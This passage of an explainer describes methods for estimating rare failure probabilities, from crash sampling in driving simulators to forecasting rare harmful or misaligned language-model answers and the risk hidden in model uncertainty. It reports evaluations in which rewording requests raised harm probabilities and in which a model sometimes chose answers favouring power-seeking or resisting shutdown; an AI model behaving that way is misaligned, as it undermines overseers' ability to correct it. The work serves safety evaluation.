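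Uesato and colleagues altered only the starting conditions. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called *Accelerated Policy Evaluation*, which alters the agent's surroundings at every step, for example by changing how often another driver accelerates. The method estimates the probability of a crash from each state, then makes moves more frequent if they raise this probability. If the chance of a crash is one in 1,000 now and would be one in 100 after the other driver accelerates, acceleration becomes ten times as likely. The method reweights each step to correct for the change.

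In one test, a simulated car turned left across the path of another vehicle. The true crash rate was 1.7 in a million, so ordinary testing would have needed 1,762,193 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a crash. The new method's estimate stabilized after about 1,000 runs, and by then about three-quarters of its simulated runs ended in a crash.

This estimate was still rough, with a typical error over five repetitions of 3.1 in a million, almost twice the true rate. An older importance-sampling method was more misleading, because it gave almost the same estimate, close to zero, on every repetition. It had produced plenty of crashes, but Xu and colleagues suspect that they were all of a few kinds. Repeated estimates can therefore agree closely and still be wrong. Accelerated Policy Evaluation also requires realistic probabilities for other drivers' behaviour and a simulator that the designer can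 adjust.

### Rare behaviour in language models

These methods suit language models because developers test a model on far fewer requests than it later receives. A model may also answer the same request differently each time, so it can still have a small probability of giving a harmful answer to a request it usually refuses.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast failures that haven't yet occurred. They measure the probability of a bad answer to each test request, then extrapolate from the ten highest. Let Q(n) be the probability level that only one request in n reaches. Their forecast is based on extreme value theory and assumes that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

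For example, suppose the level is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 100,000 for n = 1,000. The value of −ln Q(n) has then fallen from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 0.83. If each further tenfold increase in n multiplies it by the same factor, it will be 8.0 at n = 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests should therefore have a probability of about 3 in 10,000, even though none of the first 1,000 had a probability near that.

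Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two of Anthropic's 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and the base models behind them. They extrapolated from between 100 and 1,000 requests to as many as 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the ten with the highest values.

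They also varied the instructions that set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's role and forecast how often it would choose misaligned answers, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 when none of the test instructions had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

The largest extrapolation was about three orders of magnitude, while a widely used model may receive billions of requests a day. A forecast from ten data points is also sensitive to chance. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specific answer, because sampling many answers would have taken a lot of compute. And the test requests came from the same source as the later ones, so the results don't show what happens when users change their behaviour.

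*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, April 2026) applied importance sampling to language models' answers. It tested five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 313 harmful requests from a standard safety test. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but to 74% at least once when it answered each request 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

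To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, they sampled from a copy of the model altered to give harmful answers more often. They then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 answers from the original model but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

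Angell and colleagues also had another model reword the requests without changing their meaning, which often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst of 25 rewordings. A threshold of one in a billion would mean ignoring the harm for the first wording but not the second, though a user could easily have typed either. An estimate of 5 in a trillion also can't be confirmed with 10,000 ordinary answers, so the method's accuracy at such low values is unknown.

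Their method requires access to the model's weights, and it relies on an AI judge that can miss harmful answers. They tested it only on single exchanges, with models that don't reason at length before answering.

RARETRAP, a method from September 2026, works without access to a model's weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested it on ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured two kinds of wasteful behaviour, extremely long answers from all 12 models and extremely repetitive answers from the open-weight models. They did not measure harmful content.

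RARETRAP draws 1,000 random prompts and keeps the tenth that led to the longest answers. It creates variations of these prompts, again keeps the top tenth, and continues until enough answers reach the target length. In one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the target was 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The cut-offs for the top tenth were 878, then 1,719, then 8,118 tokens. In the last group, 33.5% of the answers reached the target, so the estimated probability was

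$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.335=0.000335$$

This took 3,700 answers. On average, only one of 3,700 randomly sampled answers would have been of that length. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%, from 1,900 answers. In easy cases, where the probability was at least 10%, 200 answers were enough.

Eshra and colleagues compared the method with ordinary sampling in four cases, and the average estimates agreed within the margin of error. They don't claim accuracy for much rarer events. RARETRAP generates its random prompts with the help of another language model, and changing that model altered some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as failure rates in actual use. The method also needs a graded measure such as length, so, like extreme value theory, it can't help with a catastrophe that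 has no milder versions.

### When the model behind the estimate is wrong

If a failure is too rare to find by searching, an analyst has to calculate its probability from a model of how it could happen. The Alignment Research Center is working on methods that examine the internal structure of a neural network instead of searching for inputs that make it fail. In one of its examples, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together. If each is active 1% of the time, multiplying the probabilities gives $10^{-40}$.

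That calculation treats the features as independent. If one input in a million is of an unusual kind that activates all 20, the probability of catastrophe is at least one in a million, $10^{34}$ times the estimate. No plausible error in the 1% figures could change the estimate that much. The organisation's methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in its own experiments.

A very small estimate should therefore include the chance that the model behind it is wrong. Suppose an analyst calculates a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per run, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the model is wrong and the true rate is $10^{-3}$. The overall probability of failure on the next run is

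$$0.999\times10^{-9}+0.001\times10^{-3}\;\approx\;10^{-6}$$

This is a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If C is a million, the expected loss is about 1 per run instead of 0.001. Refining the model until it gives $10^{-12}$ would barely change the total. The chance of a mistake would have to be below one in a million before the calculated rate contributed more to the total. A designer who applies a threshold to hypotheses and excludes the "wrong model" hypothesis gets $10^{-9}$ again, but this leaves out the main source of risk.

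Ordinary testing helps here, even though it could never confirm a rate of $10^{-9}$ directly. If the true rate were $10^{-3}$, 10,000 clean runs would have only about a 0.005% chance of occurring. After those runs, the probability that the model is wrong in this way falls from one in 1,000 to about 5 in 100 million, and the overall risk falls back to nearly $10^{-9}$. A smaller mistake is harder to rule out. If the alternative rate were $10^{-5}$, the overall risk would start at about $10^{-8}$, and 10,000 clean runs would hardly reduce it. The test also has to include the conditions in which the model might be wrong.

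As with the weak bridge, a risk that comes from doubt about the model doesn't build up over many runs the way an independent risk does. In this example, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million runs is only about 0.2%, compared with 63% for an independent risk of the same size. But half of that 0.2% is the chance that the model is wrong, in which case a million runs would cause a thousand catastrophes. The expected number of catastrophes is about one for both risks. If the owner can stop after the first catastrophe, the risk from model doubt is much less dangerous than the independent one, but stopping doesn't help if the robots can do their damage before anyone notices.
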